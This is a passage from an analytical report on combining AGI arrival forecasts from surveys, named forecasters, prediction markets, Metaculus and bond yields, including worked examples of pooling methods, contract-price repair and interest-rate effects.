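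The same thing happens less dramatically in the survey. For early years, most respondents give low probabilities, and a minority with high ones pulls up the mean without moving the median. For much later years, most are nearly sure the milestone will have arrived, and a minority of doubters holds the mean down. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four of the individual jobs he examined. For FAOL, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so the median depends on the few people in between.

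For planning, the mean seems the better default. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within a few years cares most about the early part of the distribution, where the median discards the most worried forecasters. The median makes more sense when an analyst suspects that many extreme answers are careless, as some will be in a long survey.

### Three forecasters in one curve

A small group makes it easier to see what is lost when forecasts are combined. In the 2023 exchange *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. Their published curves were only rough sketches, but lognormal curves with those medians and a spread σ of 1.5 come fairly close to what they said. Cotra put about 25% on arrival within three or four years, and her reconstructed curve gives 22% at four years. Erdil saw a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 75 years, and his reconstructed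 curve gives 34%. Kokotajlo's curve is the least certain because only its median comes from the exchange.

This is the chance of arrival within a given number of years from late 2023, with equal weights for all three:

| Years | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 22% | 6% | 26% | 22% | 21% | 15% |
| 13 | 78% | 50% | 23% | 50% | 50% | 51% | 40% |
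| 40 | 94% | 77% | 50% | 74% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% | 73% | 88% | 91% | 92% | 87% |

Three of the methods agree closely at 13 years. They differ more at the ends, where the mean of the probabilities gives the highest chances of both early and late arrival. Averaging the dates moves the 50% mark to 19 years, because Erdil's 40 is larger than the other two numbers combined.

The mean gives a 26% chance within four years, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from Kokotajlo's forecast. If someone found a serious mistake in Kokotajlo's reasoning and dropped that forecast, the mean would fall to 14%. Without Erdil's, it would rise to 36%. The combined curve doesn't show how much depends on one person's argument, because three forecasts of 26% would give the same mean.

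The combined curve also doesn't show what the three disagree about. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and said that if it did, his forecast would roughly match Cotra's. His dates were late because he saw no other clear route to AGI if the model was wrong. His forecast was therefore already a mixture, with about half of it close to Cotra's. Cotra built the original version of the model, and Kokotajlo used it as a starting point. An equal mixture of the three therefore puts roughly five-sixths of its weight on one family of models, although it looks like a compromise between three independent views.

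Larger groups contain a similar mix of doubt and disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the LEAP forecasts, attributes about half of the total variation across its questions to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. For a mixture, the two parts add up exactly:

variance of the mixture = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

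A panel of very unsure people can therefore have the same combined curve as a panel of confident people who contradict each other. More evidence about AI might help the unsure panel, but the confident panel should probably first find out why its members disagree.

A simple remedy is to show the spread of opinion alongside the combined curve. Adamczewski shades the area that contains the middle half of respondents. The shading runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, where the combined probability is 20%, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Earlier charts of the survey had a much narrower band around the average, which showed how far the average might move if AI Impacts had surveyed different researchers. Readers can easily mistake that band for the range of expert opinion.

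### Choosing the weights

Equal weighting is also a choice, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to improve on it in a review of ten forecasts made up to early 2023. Some forecasts were for AGI and others for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Five came from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment. Eight staff members weighted the models by how likely their assumptions were to be essentially correct, and the forecasters by how likely they were to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

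Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from the model-based forecasts, because the models start from different assumptions and at most one set is likely to be right. It combined the judgment-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, because each of those forecasters had already tried to take everything into account. The combined model-based forecast gave a 27% chance by 2050, and the combined judgment-based forecast gave 57%. These forecasts are far too old to use now, but the weights show how much the result depends on who sets them.

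Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power AGI needs by comparison with brains and evolution, received half of the weight on average, though individual staff members gave it between 14% and 83%. It gave a 47% chance of arrival by 2050. The model with the second-highest weight, Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", gave 11%, using little more than the history of effort and failure in AI research. Applying each person's weights to the same five models gives a 16% chance by 2050 for one staff member and 41% for a colleague.

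For some dates, the weights matter more than the method of combination, although Epoch AI concluded that the results were even more sensitive to the method. For 2050, using the average weights and the rounded figures in the review, the mean of probabilities gives 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%, a much smaller gap than the one between those two colleagues. The method can matter more for late dates, because some of the models give a large chance that AGI will take centuries. A weighted median would be especially fragile here. Biological anchors has almost exactly half of the weight, so a tiny change in that weight would move the median for 2050 from 25% to 47%.

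### Forecasters who read each other

The weights should also account for overlap between forecasters. One of Epoch AI's five judgments was Cotra's personal forecast, which came from an updated version of her model. Another was by Holden Karnofsky, who had drawn on several of the models in the review. Cotra also said in *AI Timelines* that she gave one other researcher's views more weight than anyone else's.

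Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the same habit in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams for four months in 2022. To explain its forecasts, one team cited Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey, and suggested that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question in depth. Deferring is sensible for an individual forecaster, but an analyst who then averages the team's forecast with Cotra's, Karnofsky's and the survey's counts some of the same opinions two or three times.

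If every pair of forecasters' errors has the same correlation ρ, averaging n of them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasters are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

Overlap also affects how to interpret agreement. Suppose three people all start at 10% and all end up at 20%. If they read the same report, the group's answer should be 20%, which is what all the methods of combining probabilities give. If each found an independent piece of evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by 2.25, so the group's odds should rise from 1 to 9 to about 1.27 to 1, or 56%. AGI forecasters rely on much the same trends and benchmarks, so their agreement should usually be treated more like the first case.

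### Track records

The most obvious basis for unequal weights is past accuracy. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress, including an article of his own from March 2025 and formal forecasts that he made for LEAP that August. Some of the clearest results concern mathematics and programming benchmarks, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, and company revenue:

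| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
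| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were too low even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The biggest miss was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth AI Impacts survey, reports that in December 2024 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

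Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, and Todd's rule of thumb is that anything they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Not every forecast underestimated the pace of change, though. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

This comparison is useful evidence, but it wasn't controlled. Todd scored his own forecasts alongside other people's, and he combined formal forecasts with numbers from an article and a scenario. The questions are also closely related, so one mistaken assumption could produce several misses at once. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and that many of his forecasts fell between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, which could explain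 several of his misses.

Other exercises partly support Todd's ranking. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, compared with 2046 for experts. After 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that participants had underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, superforecasters by the most. Superforecasters, who gave the later AGI dates, have now underestimated AI progress in two separate exercises.

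Some people did forecast the benchmarks well. In the survey of mostly junior AI professionals that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports this record alongside the group's median forecast of 2030 for HLMI, but calls it naive to draw a conclusion about HLMI from the record.

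The AI Futures Project has also erred, but in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the project's AI 2027 scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 75%, something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. The scenario was still too fast, but this is a fairly good result for one that most readers thought was wildly aggressive.

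Forecasters with a good record can also become inaccurate quickly. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, though it could arguably do so by 2023. An analyst who had used the 2016 results to set weights would have trusted AI researchers just before their forecasts fell far behind actual progress.

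### From benchmark accuracy to AGI dates

Bayes' rule gives a formula for updating weights after each result:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the forecaster gave to what happened

Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights. One gave a 40% chance that AI would pass some benchmark by now, the other gave 10%, and AI passed it. Their weights become 80% and 20%. If we treat the results as independent, five like this would give the more optimistic forecaster 99.9% of the weight. But if a single unexpectedly fast trend produced all five, they should count as closer to one result than five, and the weights should stay nearer to 80% and 20%.

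Even those weights are too lopsided for AGI dates, because predicting them also requires knowing how far a system that passes the benchmarks still is from AGI, and 18 months of scores provide little evidence about that. Two people could predict every score correctly and still disagree by 20 years about AGI if one of them thinks it needs an ability that no current benchmark measures. 80,000 Hours raises a similar concern, that forecasters' skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to something distant and unprecedented, even if their records are excellent.

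An analyst can allow for this by applying only part of the update. Say the optimist puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 60% and the other forecaster puts it at 15%. Equal weights give 37.5%, and weights of 80 and 20 give 51%. An analyst who sees only an even chance that benchmark accuracy carries over to AGI dates should go halfway, to weights of 65 and 35, which gives 44%. Todd's results seem to justify about this kind of shift, giving more weight to the people who expected fast progress while still giving everyone else substantial weight.

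Cotra had to make a similar judgment in 2023, when she counted Kokotajlo among a small group of people who had been more accurate than she was in 2020 about how transformative AI would be built and how quickly the field would move. Her median was still nine years later than his, partly because useful products had taken longer to appear than she had expected.

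## Reading a distribution from markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market roughly weights forecasters by their records, without an analyst having to choose a formula, because people who have bet well have more money to bet next time and can move prices further. So far, though, this weighting has mostly rewarded skill on questions other than when AGI will arrive.

Four platforms host the best-known AGI questions. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus scores forecasts instead of hosting trades.

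### From contract prices to a curve

A typical contract pays $1 if the milestone arrives before a given date and nothing otherwise. If "yes" costs 12 cents and "no" costs about 88 cents, the implied chance of arrival by that date is roughly 12%. Prices for contracts with different deadlines give points on the cumulative probability curve. The difference between two neighbouring prices is the probability that the milestone arrives between their deadlines.

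*Forecasting AGI* (Alvin Ånestrand, 2025) read Manifold's yearly contracts this way. In early 2025 they stood at 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. Traders therefore put 43% on AGI arriving in the three years from 2026 to 2028, including 10% on 2028 alone.

Real prices don't always rise with the date. Here is an invented series in which one pair is out of order:

| AGI by the end of | Price of "yes" | Repaired F(t) | Density |
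|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 cents | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 25 cents | 23.5% | 11.5% |
| 2029 | 22 cents | 23.5% | 0% |
| 2030 | 40 cents | 40% | 16.5% |
| Later or never | – | – | 60% |

If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, it has also arrived by the end of 2029, so the 2029 contract can't be less likely to pay out. If the 2028 contract is priced at 25 and the 2029 contract at 22, the standard fix is to replace both prices with their average, 23.5. Of all the sequences that never fall, this one is closest to the original prices in squared error. If the average were higher than the next contract's price, the analyst would average all three. Contracts with heavier trading can also be given more weight. If the 2028 contract had three times the weight of the 2029 one, the pooled price would be 24.25.

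The 0% for 2029 is a by-product of the repair and may not reflect what any trader believes, so it is safer to report 11.5% for 2028 and 2029 together. The last row can't be divided because no contract runs past 2030. The median, if there is one, is after 2030.

The same thing happens on real exchanges. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists Kalshi's prices for such an announcement on 28 March 2026. "Yes" stood at 51% for a deadline of 1 April 2028, 48% for 1 July 2028, and 56%, 57% and 62% for the starts of 2029, 2030 and 2031. Averaging the first two gives 49.5%. The differences between the last three imply a 1% chance of an announcement in 2029 and a 5% chance in 2030, or hazards of about 2% and 12%. There is no obvious reason why an announcement would be five times as likely in 2030 as in 2029. The prices make more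 sense over longer periods, with about half the probability before July 2028, 12.5% from then until the end of 2030, and 38% later or never.

When two prices are in the wrong order, a trader can buy a pair of contracts that can't lose money but can easily earn less than a savings account. In the invented series, "yes" for 2029 at 22 cents and "no" for 2028 at 75 cents cost 97 cents together. At least one of the two must pay $1, and both do if AGI arrives during 2029. But suppose the trader buys them at the end of 2026 and AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2028. The "no" contract then pays $1 after two years, when 97 cents in a savings account at 4% would have grown to $1.05.

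### The cost of tied-up money

The same problem affects contracts whose prices are in the right order. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within four years. The platform pays no interest on stakes, and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which would turn $1 into $1.17 over the four years. If "yes" costs y, then "no" costs 1 − y and has a 95% chance of paying $1. Buying "no" is worthwhile only if

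0.95 / (1 − y) ≥ 1.17

which means that y has to be at least 0.19. If "yes" costs 15 cents, the trader thinks it is worth a third of that and still has no reason to bet against it.

These are the prices at which two traders would act, assuming that every contract pays at its deadline:

| Years to deadline | Believes 5%: buys "yes" below | Believes 5%: buys "no" above | Believes 50%: buys "yes" below | Believes 50%: buys "no" above |
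|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents | 48 cents | 52 cents |
| 2 | 4.6 cents | 12.2 cents | 46 cents | 54 cents |
| 4 | 4.3 cents | 18.8 cents | 43 cents | 57 cents |
| 8 | 3.7 cents | 30.6 cents | 37 cents | 63 cents |

The trader does nothing when the market price is between the two prices. For a long shot, most of that range is above the trader's own probability, so long shots can stay overpriced. For a near-certainty, most of the range is below the trader's probability, so near-certainties can stay underpriced. For example, someone who is 95% sure that a question will resolve "yes" in four years won't pay more than 81 cents for "yes".

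This can distort the shape of a curve as well as its height. Imagine that every trader gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a year and no chance of arriving in the seven years after that. Contracts for one, two, four and eight years could still be priced at 8, 12, 18 and 30 cents, because nobody would gain by selling at those prices. An analyst who subtracted the one-year price from the eight-year price would infer a 22% chance of arrival between the first year and the eighth, though every trader puts that chance at zero.

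Traders who buy "no" can sell early at a profit if others come to agree with them, so the real range is probably narrower than in the table. It would also narrow if the platform paid interest on stakes. With interest at the full market rate, the 19-cent threshold would drop back to about 5 cents. A 2022 comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten mentions loans to traders as another possible solution to locking up money for ten years.

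### Fees, thin trading and play money

Fees widen the range further. A charge of two cents per contract would move the 19-cent threshold to 21 cents. The gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask has a similar effect. The price shown on a website may also be that of the last trade, which could be days old if few people are trading.

Sarma and colleagues point out that anyone with enough money can easily move the price in a long-dated market with few traders, and that people with a stake in AI companies may want to influence public discussion of AGI timelines. If newspapers quote the price, distorting it could be worth more to someone with such a stake than the money they lose on the trades.

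The amount traded is therefore worth checking before the price. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had attracted 249 traders and about 94,000 units of play money when it stood at 29% in the spring of 2026. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* stood at 50% with only 291 units traded. That price is almost no evidence about AGI, because Manifold offers new users 1,000 units to start with, according to its page for *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, so one new user could have outspent everyone who had traded in the 50% market.

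Play money has one advantage over real money, because traders give up no bank interest by leaving it in a contract for years. They do still give up the chance to put it into other contracts. The usual argument for trusting a market, that mistakes cost people money, is weaker when traders lose only money they couldn't have spent.

### When the payout is worth less

A contract on AGI may pay out in a world where money matters less. If AGI kills the person holding it, the payout is worthless, and if AGI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar may hardly matter. Let q be the trader's probability of AGI by the deadline, and let v be the average value of a dollar after AGI compared with its value otherwise. Leaving interest aside, the highest price worth paying for "yes" is

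y = qv / (qv + 1 − q)

Expressed as odds, the price equals the trader's own odds multiplied by v. If a dollar is worth half as much after AGI, someone who thinks the chance is 50% (odds of 1 to 1) should pay only 33 cents (odds of 1 to 2). If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and would kill the trader a quarter of the time, but otherwise leave money as useful as before, v is 0.75 and the price is about 16 cents.

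This effect lowers prices, while having to tie up money until a contract resolves can keep the prices of long shots above the probabilities traders believe. The sizes of both effects depend on interest rates, deadlines and how traders picture life after AGI, so no standard correction exists. For contracts that pay when a company announces AGI, v is probably close to 1, because the announcement could come well before AGI kills anyone or transforms the economy.

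### Paying out on an announcement

A real-money exchange needs an event it can verify, and a company's announcement is much easier to verify than AGI. The Solflare listing *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the rule for Kalshi's contract on any company, which people can trade through Solflare's cryptocurrency wallet. A company must officially say that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company must be either publicly traded or a private company whose finances or profile have been covered by at least two of the news outlets named in the rule.

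The rule doesn't require anyone to test the system, so a small listed company that wanted attention could settle the contract with a press release. The rule also bars anyone with material non-public information from trading, which is fair to the other traders but excludes the people who would know most about a coming announcement.

The opposite error is also possible, since a company might build AGI and not announce it. Ånestrand mentions a reported agreement under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, defined as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Terms like these give companies reasons, largely unrelated to what their AI can do, to adjust the timing or wording of an announcement. Ånestrand thought OpenAI might well announce AGI early as marketing, and that the announcement markets therefore overestimated the chance of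 AGI itself.

Prices in early 2025 fit that view. Manifold gave a 14% chance of AGI arriving that year, while Kalshi and Polymarket gave 24% and 27% for OpenAI announcing it. If companies announced AGI only truthfully, an announcement by OpenAI could not be more likely than AGI arriving.

A year later the gap was wider. Kalshi's price for an announcement by any company before 2029 was 56% in March 2026, compared with Manifold's 29% for AGI by the same date. The chance of an announcement has two parts:

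P(announcement) = P(AGI) × a + (1 − P(AGI)) × b

Here a is the chance of an announcement if AGI arrives, and b is the chance of one if it doesn't. Even if a is 100%, b has to be 38% to match the two prices. If a is 80%, b has to be 46%. Taken at face value, the prices imply that traders saw a large chance that some company would announce AGI by the start of 2029 without having it. Part of the gap between the prices may come from the two platforms having different users, but treating 56% as the probability of AGI is probably a big mistake.

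### How Metaculus collects distributions

Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up money because nobody stakes any. Each forecaster builds a whole distribution from one or more smooth curves, with a weight for each. Metaculus then takes each person's latest distribution and averages them into a mixture, giving newer ones more weight.

Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones. Under the formula in its FAQ, the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts hold half of the total weight. The combined forecast can therefore keep up with events even though many people never revise their answers, but it reflects far fewer current opinions than there are forecasters.

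Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) will stay open until December 2199 unless it resolves earlier. In early 2025 the page showed quartiles in 2026, 2030 and 2038, with 1.7% of the probability after 2199. The 1.7% is the closest available figure to a probability that such a system is never devised, because forecasters who think it may never happen can only put that probability after 2199.

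By July 2026, the Metaculus forecast put the chance of AGI at 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. Each interval between these dates holds a quarter of the probability, which makes the hazards easy to calculate. Between the first and second dates, the chance that AGI has not arrived falls from 75% to 50% in 2.6 years, a hazard of about 14% a year. Between the second and third, it falls from 50% to 25% in 5.9 years, or about 11% a year. As with Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve, the hazard falls much less than the density.

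### What the Metaculus questions ask

The question about general AI requires a single system to pass four tests. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately ask hard questions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and score at least 75% in every subject. It must solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt. Finally, it must do physical work with a robot.

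80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. A system that could do every remote job might fail the robotics test, while one that passed all four tests might still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. The question could also stay open because nobody runs the required tests as old benchmarks go out of use. When Ånestrand checked in early 2025, most of the best models had no published score on MMLU or APPS.

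A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests and none that involve a robot. In July 2026 its median was September 2027, three years earlier than the median for general AI, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

On a third question, the median forecast was 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. This can't simply be added to the September 2027 median for weak AGI, because medians don't add up when the distributions are strongly skewed. The sum would be January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, which would suggest that forecasters expect superintelligence before an AI that can handle the robot. If the wait for weak AGI and the wait from then to superintelligence are independent and roughly lognormal, the median date for superintelligence is about 2032. The groups of forecasters also differed, with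 about 1,800 people answering the first question and 357 answering the third.

Confusing a mean with a median can make two forecasts seem to disagree when they don't. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the Metaculus criteria and shows an "expected" (mean) year of 2036, more than five years after the Metaculus median. A lognormal curve that roughly follows the Metaculus quartiles also has a mean of about 2036, if arrivals after 2100, where Manifold's range ends, count as 2100. The two forecasts may therefore be practically the same. The Information has reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. If that date came from an expected year like this one, the report mistook a mean for a median and made the traders look more sceptical than they were.

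### The figures in 2026

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a second Kalshi series, which depends only on what OpenAI announces. The main figures from the four platforms are:

| Platform and question | Figure | Date | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 50% by September 2027 | July 2026 | One system passes the easier tests |
| Metaculus, general AI | 50% by November 2030 | July 2026 | One system passes the four harder tests |
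| Manifold, AGI | 29% before 2029 | Spring 2026 | Someone creates and publicly announces a system that can do any intellectual task a human can |
| Kalshi, any company | 56% before 2029, 62% before 2031 | 28 March 2026 | A company explicitly announces AGI |
| Kalshi, any company | 64% before 2029, 73% before 2031 | Undated listing | As above |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Undated listing | OpenAI announces AGI |
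| Polymarket, OpenAI | 11–15% during 2026 (range includes Kalshi) | Around the end of 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI |

It helps to compare these forecasts at a single date. Linear interpolation between the Metaculus quartiles gives a 32% chance of general AI before 2029 and a 65% chance of weakly general AI. Manifold's price for that date was 29%, and Kalshi's, for an announcement by any company, was 56% in March. A reader could therefore quote anything from 29% to 65% as "the market probability of AGI before 2029", and differences in definition seem to explain much of the spread.

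The dated figures are all from before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts for December. Metaculus forecasts can move a lot in a few months. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for general AI was still 2033 in February 2026.

Goodheart Labs' AGI Timelines Dashboard combines forecasts from several platforms into one, and at one point in 2026 its median was 2031. The combined forecast is convenient for following the general trend, but, as with pooling tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey, its date doesn't correspond to any single milestone. Anyone making a decision would do better to find the question closest to what they care about and read its resolution rule.

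Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable criteria probably makes market timelines shorter than those in expert surveys, because a narrow target is easier to hit. That fits the announcement contracts and the weaker Metaculus question, but it fits the harder Metaculus question less well, since its robot requirement may push the date later. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, and we can't infer what non-participants would have forecast from a scoring rule or a market price.

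### Interest rates as indirect evidence

Far more money depends on bond prices than on any AGI contract. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to save. If it goes well, they will be much richer later and would like to spend some of that wealth now. If it kills everyone, their savings will be useless. Either prospect would lead people to save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation).

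A standard textbook formula for the real interest rate r shows both effects:

r = ρ + m + θg

Here ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rose to 20%, the rate would be 21%. Long-term real rates were far below that in early 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

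The conclusion is much stronger against near-certainty than against a modest probability. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, and let q be the chance that the payment will be practically worthless to investors, because they are dead or because they are vastly richer. Investors will then pay only 1 − q of the usual price, which raises the yearly yield by

extra yield = −ln(1 − q) / 30

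If q is 50%, the yield rises by 2.3 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. If q is 10%, it rises by only 0.35 points, which an ordinary change in government borrowing could hide. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole didn't think transformative AI was very likely, but they can't show whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%.

In principle, bonds with different maturities could give a whole cumulative curve, much as contracts with different deadlines do. An analyst would calculate q from the extra yield at 5, 10 and 30 years. But nobody knows what the yields would be without AI, and an error of half a percentage point in the 30-year baseline is enough to turn a true q of zero into an estimate of 14%.

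The theory itself is open to dispute because it assumes that the people who set bond prices expect to share in the growth. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, workers who fear for their wages may save more, which would pull rates down. Even investors who are sure the market is wrong may be unable to correct it. They would have to pay to bet against long-term bonds for years, and the profit might arrive when they no longer needed it. They could borrow and spend now instead, but few people can borrow large sums at the rates governments pay.

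In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model they used, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes (extinction or an end to scarcity) as less likely. One possible explanation for this surprising response is that investors had expected even more from the releases, since prices react only to new information. But there were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news moved yields in the same weeks, so it would be unwise to change a forecast of AGI's arrival because of this result.

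Sarma and colleagues treat technology companies' spending as another implicit forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, while Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. According to figures Fortune reported in October, the four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026.

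This spending is real, but it is hard to turn into a date for AGI. The biggest spenders also make some of the boldest predictions, so their budgets and forecasts are not independent evidence. A company may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will build AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is unlikely to come soon. And a data centre can pay for itself by running coding assistants and chatbots, so building one can make sense whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045.

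## Why the curve becomes smoother, and when it should not

Most published AGI curves change gently from one year to the next, although many of the beliefs behind them would give a less smooth curve. A forecaster may expect AGI either from the next generation of data centres or only after a research breakthrough many years later, yet the published curve will often have a single rounded hump. Sometimes the hump reflects real doubt about the date. In other cases, the analyst's software or averaging produces a hump that matches nobody's beliefs.

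### Smooth is not the same as wide

A simple measure of roughness is the largest year-to-year change in either density or hazard. For example, if the yearly densities are 10%, 27%, 21%, 14% and 7%, the largest change is 17 percentage points, between the first year and the second.

A distribution's width doesn't determine how smooth it is. Someone who puts 50% on 2030 and 50% on 2060 has a very wide distribution, but it jumps by 50 points from one year to the next. Putting 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points on eight consecutive years gives a much narrower distribution whose largest jump is 5 points.

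It matters whether the measure applies to density or hazard, because the two can't both be flat. A constant hazard of 10% gives densities of 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, while a constant density gives a rising hazard.

The measure also depends on how soon the forecaster expects AGI. If a forecaster halves every waiting time but keeps the curve's shape, the density in each year roughly doubles and the change between neighbouring years roughly quadruples. Short timelines therefore look rougher on a yearly scale even when the reasoning behind them is no more uneven.

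### Where the smoothness comes from

An expert might, at the end of 2026, put a 40% chance on AGI arriving in 2027, 40% on 2031 and 20% on the years after 2040. If a survey asks for the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2031, the expert will answer 40% and 80%. A lognormal curve can pass exactly through both answers, but its smoothness comes entirely from the method. The curve puts 35% on the years 2028 to 2030, which the expert had ruled out, and less than 5% on 2031, to which the expert gave 40%. Comparing the curve with the answers would not reveal the problem, because they match exactly.

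Metaculus's input tool has a similar effect because forecasters build their distributions out of smooth curves. Our expert could enter one hump near 2027 and another near 2031, but both would be rounded, and a hurried forecaster may well enter only one.

Averaging over people also makes the density smoother, whereas taking the median can sharpen it. The largest jump in a mixture can't exceed the weighted average of the members' largest jumps, and it is usually much smaller because the members' jumps fall in different years. This smoothness reflects the reader's doubt about which forecaster is right, even if every forecaster would reject the mixture. But if all the forecasters' curves share a bump in 2030, their average will have one too.

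There is no such guarantee for the hazard. If one forecaster has a constant hazard of 50% a year and another has a constant 2%, an equal mixture has a hazard of 26% in the first year and 18% in the second. The mixture's hazard falls, even though neither forecaster's does, because the first forecaster puts most of their probability on the early years, so the hazard in later years depends more on the second.

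Averaging over definitions is harder to defend. Adamczewski's pooled curve for tasks and occupations doesn't correspond to any defined event, so its shape can't represent a belief about when one will happen.

Averaging over models of the same event is different, because a forecaster can be unsure which model is right. Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy spread probability over several distributions and reweighted them to account for AGI not having been built yet. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project combined three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the length of software tasks AI can complete, another the speed-up AI gives programmers, and the third the revenue of AI companies. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, all three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. Mixing them therefore barely widened his forecast, and he took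 the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

A single model can also produce a smooth curve if its inputs are uncertain. The simplest version of the programming model, described in the same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂( (speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1) )

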